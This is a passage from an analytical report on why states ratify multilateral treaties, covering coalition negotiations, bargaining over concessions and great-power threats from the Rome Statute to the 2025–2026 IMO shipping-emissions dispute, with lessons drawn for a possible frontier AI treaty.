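At a reviewer's suggestion, Milewicz and Snidal also tried their model on a different set of 255 environmental treaties, some of which were regional or closed to most states. The results pointed in the same direction but were mostly not statistically significant. Milewicz and Snidal suggest that these treaties were much less contentious, and that influence matters less when states have little to disagree about. This is plausible, but they offered the explanation after seeing the results, and they infer low contention only indirectly, from the fact that states ratified these treaties much faster on average. A better test would measure contention separately, for example by counting the disputes recorded during negotiations. If they are right, their original findings should be more relevant to a frontier AI treaty than the results for these 255 treaties, since a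 frontier AI treaty would almost certainly be contentious.

The data also end in 2000, when the United States was the main sponsor of the multilateral system. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) regards that era as over. China has since become the largest trading partner of many states, and the formula would score a state that moved its trade from the United States to China as more independent. Dependence on other powers mattered even before this shift. Schneider and Urpelainen (2013), in *Distributional Conflict Between Powerful States and International Treaty Ratification*, expect a state's decision to reflect its ties to every great power that takes a side, and test this on a dispute between the United States and the European Union. Trade is also only one kind of dependence. Most Western European states traded mainly with one another during the Cold War, so they score as independent even though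 they relied on American troops for their defence.

A more basic problem is that none of the study's variables measures whether a state changed a treaty's text. Milewicz and Snidal infer influence from power and independence, which could speed up ratification for other reasons. For example, powerful states have more lawyers and diplomats to handle the work. Researchers were able to compare the Kyoto Protocol's negotiated terms with what states had wanted, and they found that the terms did not predict ratification.

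The leading state may also affect what kind of treaty emerges. In a model by Randall Stone and his co-authors, a large leading state forms a narrow coalition whose members contribute a lot, while a smaller one forms a broad coalition whose members contribute little. Treaties made without the United States might therefore attract more members because they demand less. That could explain high membership, but not why the most powerful and independent states ratify first.

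Another rival explanation is that Europe's new democracies, few of which were powerful, were especially ready to ratify. Elsig, Milewicz and Stürchler (2011) emphasised this in *Who is in love with multilateralism?*, a study of 76 treaties. When Milewicz and Snidal added new democracies to their own model, they found that these states ratified about 29 per cent faster, but the result for power and independence changed little. Both explanations could therefore be partly right.

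### The Rome Statute

The statistical study treats each state's power separately, but states often negotiate in groups. A coalition can give its members influence that none of them would have alone. The negotiations over the International Criminal Court are a well-documented example.

In the late 1980s the leader of Trinidad and Tobago, a small Caribbean country, asked the United Nations to consider a permanent international criminal court again. *Extending Enforcement* (Welch and Watkins) describes the states that then pushed it through as mostly small and outside great-power politics. These states called themselves the "like-minded group" and wanted an independent prosecutor and a court that could act without the Security Council's permission. By the final conference in Rome in 1998 the group had 60 members, and Human Rights Watch (1998) listed Canada, Australia, South Korea, South Africa,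 Brazil, Senegal and nearly all of Europe except France among them. The United States, Russia and China were in the minority on the main questions.

According to Human Rights Watch's *International Criminal Court*, the group agreed on six broad principles before the conference and set up working groups on the most disputed points. During the first weeks in Rome it kept announcing new members from Africa and eastern Europe, which helped draw in undecided states. Because its members came from every region, opponents couldn't present the dispute as one between rich and poor countries. Britain had broken with the other permanent members of the Security Council in December 1997, when it opposed giving any one of them a veto over investigations.

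The Rome conference adopted the statute of the International Criminal Court by 120 votes to 7, with 21 abstentions. The statute allowed the prosecutor to open investigations without a request from a state or the Security Council, gave no permanent member a veto, and allowed the court to try war crimes committed in civil wars.

Human Rights Watch, which campaigned for the court and so had some reason to stress the coalition's success, also gives a long list of what the United States won. The court must defer to national prosecutions, a state can refuse to cooperate on grounds of national security, and states have two opportunities to challenge the court's jurisdiction. The negotiators also narrowed the definitions of some crimes and limited the prosecutor's powers. To placate the United States, they cut parts of a South Korean proposal that would have let the court act whenever the country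 holding a suspect or the victims' country accepted its jurisdiction. They refused only at the end, when the United States asked to exempt officials of non-member states who were carrying out official duties.

The United States thus had a large influence on the text but did not ratify it. France also started outside the like-minded group. France secured a clause allowing new members to reject the court's jurisdiction over war crimes for seven years, then voted for the statute and ratified it in 2000. The French case fits Milewicz and Snidal's argument well. The American case suggests that influence leads to ratification only if it extends to the terms a government considers essential.

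The coalition's members did not all ratify quickly either. Senegal was the first state to ratify, in February 1999, but Chile did not ratify until 2009 and the Philippines not until 2011. A lack of influence over the text can't have been the main obstacle for Chile and the Philippines, since they had backed the winning side.

Some of the like-minded states had wanted to stop bargaining with the United States and start the court without it. The Los Angeles Times (1998) reported from the conference that these states expected the United States to join once it saw how the court worked. The court opened in 2002, and the United States has still not joined.

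### The Mine Ban Convention

The states behind the ban on anti-personnel mines went further and chose the forum and the voting rules themselves. Talks in Geneva to tighten an existing weapons treaty had ended in May 1996 with only modest new limits on mines, although more than 40 states already supported a complete ban. The talks ran by consensus, so any participant could block a ban. In *An international ban on anti-personnel mines*, Maslen and Herby (1998), who took part in the negotiations for the International Committee of the Red Cross, describe what happened next.

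In October 1996 Canada hosted a meeting of states that favoured a ban on anti-personnel mines. At the end, its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised the other governments by inviting them back to sign a treaty before the end of 1997. Austria wrote a first draft within weeks and revised it after each round of talks, while a core group of governments from several regions met informally to plan the process. In June 1997, 97 states signed a declaration in Brussels that set out the essential elements of a ban. Only states that supported the declaration could vote at the final conference in Oslo, where a two-thirds majority could decide any question the delegates could not agree on. A state that wanted to weaken the treaty therefore had to accept its main aims before it could vote, and could not block it alone afterwards.

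The United States had preferred to negotiate in the UN Conference on Disarmament, according to the Arms Control Association's *Closing In On a Landmine Ban*. That body also works by consensus. Leklem's *U.S. To Join 'Ottawa Process'; Will Seek Changes to Treaty* reported that on 18 August, two weeks before the Oslo conference opened, the United States announced that it would take part after all and ask for changes. The main change it sought was an exception for mines in Korea. According to Peace Magazine, it also wanted permission to keep certain anti-personnel mines that protect anti-tank mines, a nine-year delay, and a right to withdraw at 90 days' notice or during a conflict.

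Canada's conduct at this point shows that dependence can affect even the leader of a coalition. Near the end of the conference, its prime minister, Jean Chrétien, telephoned President Clinton to discuss dropping every American demand except a long delay. The Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, reported that campaigners and the most committed governments denounced the idea. The delegates refused the American changes and adopted a complete ban. Canada was one of the three states that ratified the treaty on the day it opened for signature, even though the United States had rejected it. The statistical model predicts the opposite for a powerful but dependent state, although one case can't overturn a tendency across 152 states.

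The coalition was more flexible with others. The first draft gave members five years to clear mines already in the ground, which was impossible for the most heavily mined countries. The final text allows ten years and lets members apply for extensions of up to ten years at a time. It also extends the deadline for destroying stockpiles from one year to four. At Mexico's request, the treaty includes a clause that prevents a withdrawal from taking effect in the middle of a war. (Several European states have since withdrawn.) Mozambique and Cambodia, two of the most heavily mined countries, had both ratified by the end of 1999.

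Eleven states had ratified by the end of April 1998, including Belize, Niue, San Marino and Trinidad and Tobago. Most were not powerful and probably had little influence over the text. They also gave up very little by joining, which more easily explains why they ratified so quickly.

This method failed to bring in many of the states that mattered most to the problem. Russia, China, India, Pakistan and both Koreas stayed away or only observed, and none of them has joined. A mine ban is still useful without them, because each member makes its own land safer by clearing its mines. A frontier AI treaty negotiated in the same way would probably achieve much less if the states with the leading developers stayed outside, because the danger it was meant to limit would remain.

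### Small island states

Small island states have the least individual power of any group in treaty negotiations. In 1990 some of them formed the Alliance of Small Island States, which negotiates on climate change. Its 39 members now make up about a fifth of the United Nations' membership but produce well under 1 per cent of the world's emissions.

The alliance has had the most influence over the topics treaties cover and the goals they state. In 1994 it put forward the first draft of what became the Kyoto Protocol. The draft would have required industrialised countries to cut carbon dioxide emissions to 20 per cent below the 1990 level by 2005. The protocol that governments adopted three years later set a target of about 5 per cent, over a later period. In the negotiations for the Paris Agreement of 2015, the islands and their allies campaigned for a limit of 1.5 degrees of warming, where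 most large states had been working towards 2 degrees. The agreement commits its members to keep warming well below 2 degrees and to pursue efforts towards 1.5. It also includes an article on loss and damage from climate change, as the islands wanted, but the accompanying decision rules out basing liability or compensation on that article.

The islands thus had more success with the treaties' aims than with obligations that would have cost large states money. They still ratified very quickly. Fiji was the first state to ratify the Kyoto Protocol, and 13 of the 15 states that ratified the Paris Agreement on the day it opened for signature belonged to the alliance. Their influence over the terms may have been one reason, but they also had much to gain from other countries' cuts and almost no emissions of their own to reduce. Early ratification was also a way to put pressure on larger states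 while giving up little.

### Binding a stronger neighbour

Some states join a treaty mainly to limit what another member can do, a strategy researchers call binding. A weak state can't stop a strong one from acting as it likes, but it may be able to get the strong one to accept rules that apply to both.

A strong state needs a reason to accept limits on itself. After 1945, the United States created institutions that bound it as well as its allies, though it did not always respect their principles (Harvard Magazine, 2004). In *After Victory* (2001), the political scientist John Ikenberry argued that such restraint is a bargain. The leading state gives up some freedom of action, and in return other states accept its leadership without constant pressure, which makes its position easier to maintain and more likely to last.

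Latin American governments tried to bind the United States after it had repeatedly sent troops to Central America and the Caribbean in the early twentieth century. At Montevideo in 1933 they persuaded it to sign a convention declaring that no state has the right to intervene in another's affairs. The 1948 charter of the Organization of American States repeated the rule. The United States nevertheless helped to overthrow the government of Guatemala in 1954 and landed troops in the Dominican Republic in 1965. It then sought the organisation's approval for a joint force for the Dominican intervention, so the rule at least affected how it acted.

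In negotiating its 1988 free trade agreement with the United States, Canada sought limits on the special duties that Washington puts on imports it considers subsidised or unfairly cheap. Its negotiators walked out of the talks over the issue in 1987. The two countries then agreed that joint panels could review such duties and issue binding rulings, and NAFTA extended the arrangement to Mexico. In a long dispute over Canadian timber, the United States kept collecting duties after losing before the panels. It settled in 2006 and returned about four-fifths of the roughly 5 billion dollars it had collected. Canada's timber exporters probably did better than they would have without the panels, though not as well as the agreement promised.

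A treaty binds states through its safeguards as well as its main rules. The Loop points to vetoes and exit clauses as safeguards that matter to weaker states in international organisations. A veto lets a state block decisions that would harm it and ask for something in return for its agreement, and an exit clause makes its threat to leave more believable.

This motive leads to a different prediction from Milewicz and Snidal's. A state that wants a treaty to restrain the United States values it much more when the United States is a member. Dependent states should care most about US membership, because they have the most to fear from an unrestrained partner. States in the Americas have joined regional treaties somewhat faster when the United States took part, but its participation made no clear difference to how fast they joined global ones. The two motives can coexist. Powerful and independent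 states may welcome a treaty they can write without the United States, while its neighbours look for one that includes it.

### Why states hide their minimum terms

Negotiators could trade concessions for ratifications efficiently if they knew the least that each government would accept. But a government that reveals its minimum can expect to be offered nothing more, so even one that would ratify the existing draft has an incentive to claim that it needs changes.

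*The Limits of Information Revelation in Multilateral Negotiations* (Cope and Morrow, 2021) uses a mathematical model to work out what states will reveal. In the model, states say how they would like to trade one issue against another, but not what they need in order to ratify. If one state cares most about deadlines and another about inspections, both can gain by saying so and exchanging support, but a state that reveals the minimum it would accept only helps the other side. The model also shows that negotiators can't always tell which states need a concession and which would merely like one.

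Suppose, for illustration, that each new member is worth 5 to the states already committed to a treaty, or 3 if it receives a special exemption. Some of the states asking for the exemption would stay out without it, while the rest would ratify anyway, and the committed states cannot tell which are which. If they grant every request, they gain 3 from each state. If they refuse every request, they gain 5 from each state that was bluffing and nothing from the others. When half of the requests are genuine, refusing brings an average of 2.5 per state, so the committed states do better to grant them all, even though some of the exemptions are unnecessary. When only a fifth are genuine, refusing brings an average of 4, so they do better to refuse. The states with a real need then stay out, although exempting them would have left everyone better off.

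The negotiators in Rome faced this problem with the United States. They gave way on many points without knowing whether any set of concessions short of a full exemption would persuade it to join. In Oslo the delegates discussed a general transition period, but dropped the idea when the United States did not consider it enough for it to join early. The United States might not have ratified either treaty even if the conferences had met its demands, since approval would still have required two-thirds of the Senate. Its staying out therefore doesn't show that those demands were its true minimum.

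Deep cooperation can leave some states vulnerable but not others. Urpelainen, whose model of uncertain outside options appeared in the discussion of side payments, finds that a forum where states can describe their needs is not enough to make such cooperation possible between the two groups, because states lose nothing by making false claims.

Negotiators can discourage exaggerated claims of hardship by tying a concession to something that others can check. The Montreal Protocol's grace period depended on consumption per person, so a heavy user could not get it by pleading hardship. Under the Mine Ban Convention, a state that wants more than ten years to clear its minefields has to apply to the other members for an extension and justify the delay. A country with few mines therefore gains little by exaggerating the problem during the negotiations.

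## Threats and rewards from great powers

Negotiators can win over a reluctant government by changing a treaty's text. A great power can also use explicit pressure, which is a threat or promise tied to another government's choice about the treaty. This pressure needs no treaty clause, unlike the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions, and a single power can aim it at particular states, either to bring them in or to keep them out. Governments may also act on a guess about what a stronger partner wants, without any threat, but that is a separate explanation.

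### What pressure needs in order to work

Explicit pressure works only when four conditions are all met. The great power must care about this particular state's choice. It must control something the state values, such as aid, access to its market or military protection. The state must believe the great power will withhold it. And the state must value it more than its own position on the treaty.

Suppose that ratifying a treaty is worth 3 to a state, and that a great power threatens to cut off aid worth 10 if it ratifies. The state will give way if it puts the chance of the cut above 30 per cent. More generally, if ratifying is worth *v*, the threatened loss is *L* and the state thinks the power will act with probability *p*, the state gives way when

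*pL* > *v*.

If the aid were worth only 2, the state would ratify even if it were certain to lose all of it. A bigger threat doesn't always work better, because carrying it out usually harms the great power more as well, so the state may doubt that the power will act. The same formula applies when the state promises not to ratify in return for a reward, with *L* as the reward and *p* as the chance that the power delivers it.

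A great power must deliver a promised reward when a state complies, but it has to carry out a threat only when a state refuses. Threats therefore seem to take fewer resources than rewards when a power wants to influence many small states at once, as long as few of them refuse. If 30 out of 50 threatened states refuse, the power must either punish all 30 or reveal that it was bluffing.

### The US campaign against the International Criminal Court

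When the Rome Statute took effect on 1 July 2002, the US government feared that the International Criminal Court would try American soldiers or officials, so it asked other governments to sign bilateral agreements promising not to surrender Americans to the Court. It cited Article 98 of the statute as the legal basis. That article bars the Court from requesting a surrender that would make a state break certain agreements with another country. Many of these governments had already ratified the statute, so the campaign mainly tested whether they would keep that commitment rather than whether they would ratify.

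The American Servicemembers' Protection Act of 2002 barred US military aid to members of the International Criminal Court from July 2003, but let the president exempt states that signed an agreement shielding US personnel from the Court. In late 2004, Congress extended the restriction to some economic aid.

The United States cared about almost every state's answer, because an American could in principle face arrest anywhere. But the act exempted NATO members and several other allies, including Australia and South Korea, whose armed forces the United States relied on. Canada, as a NATO member, could therefore refuse without penalty under the act.

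Romania signed first, in August 2002, and by mid-2005 the United States counted about 100 non-surrender agreements. Many were with states outside the Court, the subject of *The Proliferation of Bilateral Non-Surrender Agreements Among Non-Ratifiers of the Rome Statute* (Tan 2003). Those states had no general duty to surrender anyone to the Court, so they gave up little by signing. The total therefore overstates what the threats achieved. More than 50 governments, including Brazil and South Africa, publicly refused to sign.

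The sums at stake help explain the refusals. When the ban began, the United States suspended military aid to 35 states, but this came to only about $48 million, or an average of $1.4 million per state. Colombia, which received far more American military aid than any other country in Latin America, signed an agreement in September 2003. Mexico ratified the Rome Statute in October 2005 without signing one, although this put some of its American aid at risk. Mexico depends on the United States mainly for trade, which the act did not affect. A state's overall dependence can thus be a poor guide to *L*, which includes only what the great power threatens to take away.

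Money explains only part of why some states signed and others refused. In *Who Keeps International Commitments and Why?*, Kelley (2007) found that the threats moved some governments, but that many that refused stressed the Court's moral value and the importance of keeping their word. States that strongly supported the Court and had a strong rule of law at home were more likely to refuse. In terms of the formula, breaking a commitment was itself a loss for these states, which raised *v*.

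A government's stated reasons are weak evidence, since it can easily cite principles when upholding them costs only 1.4 million dollars. The link with the rule of law is better evidence because it doesn't depend on what governments said. But states with a strong rule of law also tend to be richer and to need less aid, and many of them are in Europe, where the EU was defending the Court. Because the United States made the same request to members and non-members, researchers can use Kelley's comparison to check whether law-abiding states refused because they had made a commitment or because they disliked the request.

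### The Cartagena Protocol

Most of the threats in the dispute over the Court came from one side, but the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, which governments adopted in 2000, set two great powers against each other. The protocol governs trade in living genetically modified organisms, such as seeds. An exporter must obtain the importing country's consent before the first shipment of any organism meant for release into the environment, and the importing country may refuse even if the evidence of harm is incomplete. The EU promoted this right to refuse under the name "precautionary principle". The United States, the largest exporter of modified crops, wanted governments to restrict trade only on firm scientific evidence.

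Schneider and Urpelainen use this conflict to test a theory about rival powers. A power that challenges the existing rules needs other states to join its treaty, because only wide membership will make its approach the international norm. They therefore expect that power to entice other states to ratify, and a power content with the existing rules to discourage them. If so, a state should be more likely to ratify the more it depends on the EU, and less likely the more it depends on the United States. In their statistical analysis, third countries' decisions did vary with their ties to both powers.

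Schulze and Tosun (2016) reached a similar result in *Rival Regulatory Regimes in International Environmental Politics*. States that relied more on the American market for their food exports tended to be less likely to ratify, while states that had applied to join the EU were more likely to. Schulze and Tosun suggest that the American effect comes from trade and the European one from the prospect of membership, a far larger reward than most treaties can offer.

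Neither study directly observed a threat or a promise. A country that sells food to the United States may stay out of the protocol because its own farmers want rules like the American ones. Canada and Argentina both grow modified crops on a large scale and stayed out, even though Argentina has never depended much on the American market. Membership applications are also an imprecise measure of the EU's influence. Albania ratified in February 2005, according to the International Trade Centre's *Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety to the 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity*, but applied to join the EU only in 2009, so the measure would miss any influence the hope of membership had before then.

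Latin America offers a harder test of European influence, because the United States has long been the dominant outside power there and no Latin American state can hope to join the EU. Schulze and Tosun's *Do EU Environmental Policy Preferences Affect Latin America?* examines 17 states in the region for this reason, following their decisions from 1992 to 2011. Mexico ratified the protocol in August 2002, despite its dependence on the United States. In 2003 it agreed with the United States and Canada on relaxed paperwork for grain shipments, which protected most of the trade that Washington cared about. A dependent state can sometimes join a treaty its partner dislikes by limiting the damage to that partner.

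One episode did involve an open penalty. *The next trade war?* (Brack, Falkner and Goll, 2003) described the dispute that the United States began at the World Trade Organization in May 2003 over the EU's halt on approvals of genetically modified products. The United States had expected Egypt to join the complaint. Egypt, which sells much of its farm produce in Europe, pulled out, and the United States shelved plans for a free trade agreement with it. Egypt did not return to the complaint, and it ratified the Cartagena Protocol that December. Governments usually fight harder to keep what they have than to gain something new, and Egypt already had its sales to Europe, whereas the trade agreement was only a possible future gain.

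### The nuclear weapons ban treaty

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons bans its members from having nuclear weapons, hosting them, or helping anyone else to use or threaten to use them. It opened for signature in September 2017 and now has more than 70 parties. No nuclear-armed state has joined, nor has any state whose defence plans rely on American nuclear weapons.

In October 2016 the United States sent its NATO allies a paper that pressed them to vote against holding the negotiations, rather than abstain, and to stay away if the talks went ahead. Nearly all complied. The Netherlands abstained, attended the talks because its parliament insisted, and then cast the only vote against the finished text.

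The allies' behaviour is weak evidence of whether threatening to withdraw protection works, because most of them would have stayed out of the treaty without any pressure. Their governments regarded American nuclear weapons as part of their own defence, and the treaty would have required them to give that up. The threat may still be very effective, since protection against attack is probably the most valuable thing a great power can withhold.

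Sweden is more informative because it had no American guarantee at the time and voted for the treaty in 2017. Swedish newspapers then reported that the US defence secretary, James Mattis, had warned that signing would damage the two countries' military cooperation. In 2019 an official inquiry advised against joining, partly because of the effect on that cooperation, and the government announced that it would not sign for the time being. Sweden was also growing more worried about Russia in those years, which made cooperation with the United States more valuable and would have pushed Sweden away from signing even without a warning.

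The pressure had much less effect on states whose defence does not involve American nuclear weapons. Mexico helped lead the campaign for the treaty and ratified it in January 2018. Palau followed in May, although the United States is responsible for its defence. The Philippines, which has a defence treaty with the United States, ratified in 2021. Canada depends on the United States for trade about as much as Mexico does, but unlike Mexico it belongs to NATO, and it did not join the treaty.

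In October 2020, when the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons was three ratifications short of the 50 it needed, the United States wrote to governments that had ratified it. According to press reports, the letter called ratification a strategic error and asked them to withdraw. None withdrew. Jamaica, Nauru and Honduras ratified within days, and the treaty entered into force in January 2021. Honduras sends much of its exports to the United States and receives large remittances from migrants there. But the reports mention no specific penalty, and the United States would have found it hard to justify a serious one over a treaty that did not require Honduras to change anything it was doing.

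### The shipping rules

In 2025 the United States made far more specific threats, this time over emissions from ships. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that regulates shipping, has 176 members with one vote each. Its proposed Net-Zero Framework would set two standards for ship fuel emissions and tighten both every year. As Zaritsky and Patrick explain in *Who Gets to Tax the Seas?* (2026), ships that missed the standards would pay into a fund, which would reward the cleanest ships and compensate poorer countries for higher transport costs. The fund would collect $10 billion to $15 billion a year, according to The Maritime Executive's *Trump Takes Aim at IMO and the Net Zero Framework*.

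This dispute concerned adoption, not ratification. Amendments to the IMO's pollution treaty need the votes of two-thirds of the member states that take part. They then normally bind every member after a set period unless enough members object, so most governments never decide separately whether to ratify. An opponent can therefore stop the rule for everyone by preventing the vote. Threats that work against adoption might fail against ratification, because an opponent of ratification has to keep each state out separately for as long as the treaty remains open.

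The material stakes for the United States were modest. Zaritsky and Patrick put the cost at about 15 dollars per American a year by 2030, and argue that the Trump administration objected mainly to a charge that the US Treasury would neither collect nor spend. Friedman, Bearak and Smialek report in *Trump officials accused of bullying tactics to kill a climate measure* that the State Department also saw early on that it could win this fight, and thought the issue would excite the president. A great power may therefore care more about a treaty than the treaty's cost to it would suggest.

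In April 2025 the American delegation walked out of the talks and threatened "reciprocal measures" against countries that backed the framework. States still approved the text in principle, by 63 votes to 16, with 24 abstentions.

The threats then became more specific. In August the US Department of Energy (2025) published a statement in which four cabinet secretaries rejected the framework and warned of US retaliation against its supporters. Beveridge & Diamond's *Net Zero Framework for International Shipping Postponed for One Year* lists the measures threatened on the eve of the October session: limits on port access, visa restrictions, port fees, penalties and sanctions. The administration also threatened sanctions against individual officials.

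Nine American, European and developing-country diplomats told Friedman and colleagues about the US threats. An Asian ambassador was told that his country's sailors could no longer go ashore in American ports. Caribbean diplomats were told that the United States might bar them from entering. The Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, phoned several governments himself, and the energy secretary, Chris Wright, said he had spoken to officials in about 20 countries. Most of the harshest threats went to small or poor states that depend on the United States. Such states are efficient targets at the IMO because each one's vote counts as much as China's.

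The administration denied making personal threats but agreed that it had derailed the deal. The diplomats spoke anonymously, and they had some reason to blame the Americans because they had wanted the framework to pass. But European officials gave similar accounts in E&E News' *US accused of threatening EU diplomats in bid to kill shipping rules*, and the US had publicly threatened sanctions, visa restrictions and port fees.

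On 17 October Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn the session for a year. Lloyd's List reported that the motion passed by 57 votes to 49, with 21 abstentions and eight states absent. It would have failed if four of its supporters had voted the other way.

The threats could hurt many of the states that changed sides. Liberia has the world's largest ship registry, with 16 per cent of global tonnage, and the Bahamas has almost 4 per cent. Both earn money by registering foreign owners' ships, and higher American port fees could drive those owners to other flags. The Journal of Commerce attributes both reversals to American pressure. Panama, which also has a large registry, voted for the delay too, according to S&P Global's *IMO member states delay green bunker talks by a year* (2025).

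China and India also switched from supporting the IMO's Net Zero Framework to supporting the delay, though neither is easy to frighten with visa restrictions. Researchers at University College London, whose analysis appears in India Shipping News' *Post-mortem on IMO’s Net Zero Framework discussions*, consider American and Saudi pressure central but say that it is difficult to separate the causes of the full shift since April. A State Department official told Friedman and colleagues that the American and Saudi campaign had helped countries with reservations of their own to vote against the plan. If so, some governments may have welcomed the pressure as an excuse. Only a government's private discussions could show whether it yielded to the pressure or used it as an excuse, because its vote would be the same in either case.

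Events in 2026 suggest that the threats changed votes more than opinions. In February, *Trump delayed a global carbon tax* (Schonhardt, 2026) described a draft US cable warning dozens of countries against the charge. In March, the United States formally asked the IMO to stop considering the framework, according to the National Law Review's *IMO Net-Zero Framework* (2026). Despite this continued pressure, 59 states accepted the original text as the basis for further work at the spring session, according to World Ports' *The IMO pendulum swings back towards the Net Zero Framework*. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Delays Decisions but Maps Steps for Net-Zero Framework* (2026) gives a range of 55 to 59. In September, the framework again survived largely intact, according to *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks* (Schuler, 2026).

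It is easier for a government to support the framework in a discussion than to vote to adopt it, so these numbers don't prove that it would have passed. The opponents did not need to win the argument, since every delay left shipping without the charge. Ship & Bunker's *IMO Working Group Ends With No Agreed Text* (2026) reports that the November talks ended with no agreed text, although most of the states that spoke still backed the original design. Some delegations had begun to argue that the pollution treaty did not permit compulsory payments at all, according to Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026).

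By 3 December 2026, governments were about to postpone adoption again and reopen both the emissions targets and the payment scheme, as Schuler reported in *IMO Net-Zero Framework Faces Major Overhaul as Climate Talks Stall Again* (2026). The rules would take effect in 2029 instead of 2027. One compromise would relax the targets until 2040 and tighten them afterwards, according to Cyprus Mail's *IMO chief warns of another six-month delay as shipping rules could slip* (2026). The American campaign has therefore delayed the rules by at least two years and possibly weakened the text, but it has not persuaded most members to abandon the idea.

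### When pressure fails or backfires

Pressure is hard to keep up when it also hurts the power that applies it. The cuts in military aid over the International Criminal Court ended training programmes that gave the United States contacts among foreign officers, and American commanders complained that China and others were filling the gap. In 2006 the Secretary of State, Condoleezza Rice, compared some of the cuts to the United States shooting itself in the foot. Congress lifted the ban on military training that year and the rest of the ban on military aid in 2008. Governments that had kept refusing to sign immunity agreements with the United States regained access to both. A great power that withheld advanced chips or cloud services over a frontier AI treaty could face the same problem if a rival could supply them.

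A penalty also loses its force once the great power has imposed it. A state that has lost its aid gains nothing from giving way unless it expects to get the aid back, so the great power has to offer to restore it. Punishing more states makes each one less isolated. When 35 governments lose aid on the same day, a refusal looks less like a bilateral quarrel with Washington.

Threats fail more often than they backfire. A threat backfires only when it makes a state more likely to do what the great power opposes, which can happen if the threat is public and giving in would humiliate a government in front of its voters. No threat in the cases here clearly backfired. Jamaica, Nauru and Honduras ratified the nuclear ban just after the American letter, but they had almost certainly decided to do so before it was sent, because governments usually prepare a ratification for months.

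These cases probably also understate what great powers can achieve. A government that would give way at a hint doesn't need to be threatened openly, so open threats go mainly to governments that have already resisted. The failure rate of open threats is therefore a poor guide to how often dependent states defer to a stronger partner. Private threats that worked are also undercounted, because neither side has much reason to reveal them.

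### Dependence on two rivals

A state that depends on two rival powers might be freer than one that depends on a single power, because it can use each to offset the other. It might also be unable to act at all, because either choice will anger one of them. Suppose, for example, that ratifying a treaty is worth 2 to a state. The power that opposes the treaty will impose a loss of 4 if the state ratifies, and the power that supports it will do the same if the state refuses. The state can also delay the decision.

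| Choice | Supporter tolerates delay | Supporter treats delay as refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Ratify | −2 | −2 |
| Refuse openly | −4 | −4 |
| Delay | 0 | −4 |

If the supporter tolerates delay, the state does best to wait, even though it likes the treaty. If the supporter also punishes delay, the two threats cancel out and the state follows its own preference by ratifying, but it still ends up worse off than if neither power had taken an interest. The state would do better if each power offered 4 instead of threatening to take it away, because it would then get 6 by ratifying and 4 by refusing.

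Statistical studies can miss the difference between states that face no pressure from great powers and states that face opposing pressures. Suppose that heavy dependence on a treaty's supporter multiplies a state's rate of ratification by 1.5, and that heavy dependence on its opponent multiplies it by 0.6. A simple model gives a state that depends on both a multiplier of 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. With a starting rate of 10 per cent a year, 38 per cent of such states would have ratified after five years, against 41 per cent of states that depend on neither. Researchers would have to test whether states that depend on both powers ratify more slowly than the two separate effects predict, which would indicate paralysis, or follow their own preferences more closely, which would indicate freedom.

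The vote on the shipping rules gives some support to the idea of paralysis. Japan and South Korea, which rely on the United States for their defence, backed the framework in April but abstained in October on the vote to delay it, according to CIMAC's *Extraordinary IMO MEPC meeting fails to adopt Net Zero Framework*. So did Greece and Cyprus, which were under pressure from the United States, while most of the EU voted against the delay. Greece and Cyprus may have abstained for their own reasons, however. Both have large shipping industries, and they later joined Italy and Malta in calling for commercially practical rules, according to Cyprus Mail's *IMO emissions deal slips towards 2027 as Cyprus shipowners are left waiting* (2026).

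Delay favours the rival that prefers the existing rules, since that power needs other states only to do nothing. If all 21 states that abstained in October 2025 had voted against the adjournment, it would have failed by 70 votes to 57.

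## Following the partners a state depends on

A government may do what its partners want even when they make no threat or offer, because it expects them to react to its choice. For example, it might guess that ignoring a partner's treaty will make that partner less helpful with a loan or a border dispute two years later. Political scientists call this anticipated reaction.

The guess is reasonable because states deal with one another on many subjects over a long time. Sometimes they exchange favours of equal value, as when two countries agree to cut tariffs on the same day. At other times they rely on what the political scientist Robert Keohane calls diffuse reciprocity. Each government helps its partners without keeping exact accounts and expects them to help in return later, perhaps on an unrelated matter. A state that stays out of a treaty its partners value therefore risks losing goodwill,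 even if none of them has named a penalty.

Small risks from several partners can add up. Suppose that joining a treaty costs a state 2 and brings it no direct benefit, and that its three partners have already joined. Their goodwill is worth 5, 3 and 2 to the state, which thinks it has a 25 per cent chance of losing each partner's goodwill if it stays out. The expected loss from staying out is

0.25 × (5 + 3 + 2) = 2.5,

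so the state joins. No partner would be enough alone, since even the most important one accounts for only 1.25 of the loss. If that partner opposes the treaty instead, joining puts 1.25 at risk and staying out also puts 1.25 at risk. The partners then cancel out, and the state stays out to avoid the cost of 2.

### Other reasons to follow a partner

States also follow one another for reasons other than goodwill. *State power and diffusion processes in the ratification of global environmental treaties* (Yamagata, Yang and Galaskiewicz, 2016) describes four ways in which one country's policy can affect another's: coercion, competition, learning and emulation. Anticipated reaction doesn't fit neatly into this list. The paper defines coercion broadly enough to include placating a more powerful country, but a threat requires the more powerful country to do something, whereas a weaker state can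 anticipate a reaction before the other has done anything.

| Reason for following | What a partner's ratification changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipated reaction | The goodwill the state expects to lose by staying out | It fears less help on later matters |
| Coercion | A specific reward or penalty | A partner that has joined threatens to cut aid |
| Learning | What the state knows about the treaty | A similar country finds the rules cheap to apply |
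| Imitation | What the government considers normal | Most countries that share its language have joined |
| Competition | The state's position against its rivals | A rival attracts investors by joining |

Each reason would lead a state to follow different countries. A government that wants to learn about a treaty should watch countries like its own, even if it hardly trades with them. Bernauer and Perrin (2010) argue that other countries' ratifications can signal how much a treaty costs to carry out and how it affects competitiveness. A government that worries about competition should watch countries that sell the same goods, and it might prefer to stay out if the treaty raises its rivals' costs. A government that worries about how other countries will react should follow those that control what it needs, even if they are very unlike it.

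Losing one partner's goodwill can damage a state's reputation with others. The political scientist Hugh Ward, as summarised by Yamagata and colleagues, argued that a state with many ties through international organisations is less likely to free-ride on environmental problems, because it fears losing its reputation for being trustworthy and because its partners can monitor it more easily.

### Scoring a dependence network

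Researchers can measure how far a state's dependence network has accepted a treaty by adding up the weights of the partners that have ratified:

score = *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + *w*₃*r*₃ + …

For a trade network, *w* is a partner's share of the state's trade, and *r* is 1 if that partner has ratified and 0 if not.

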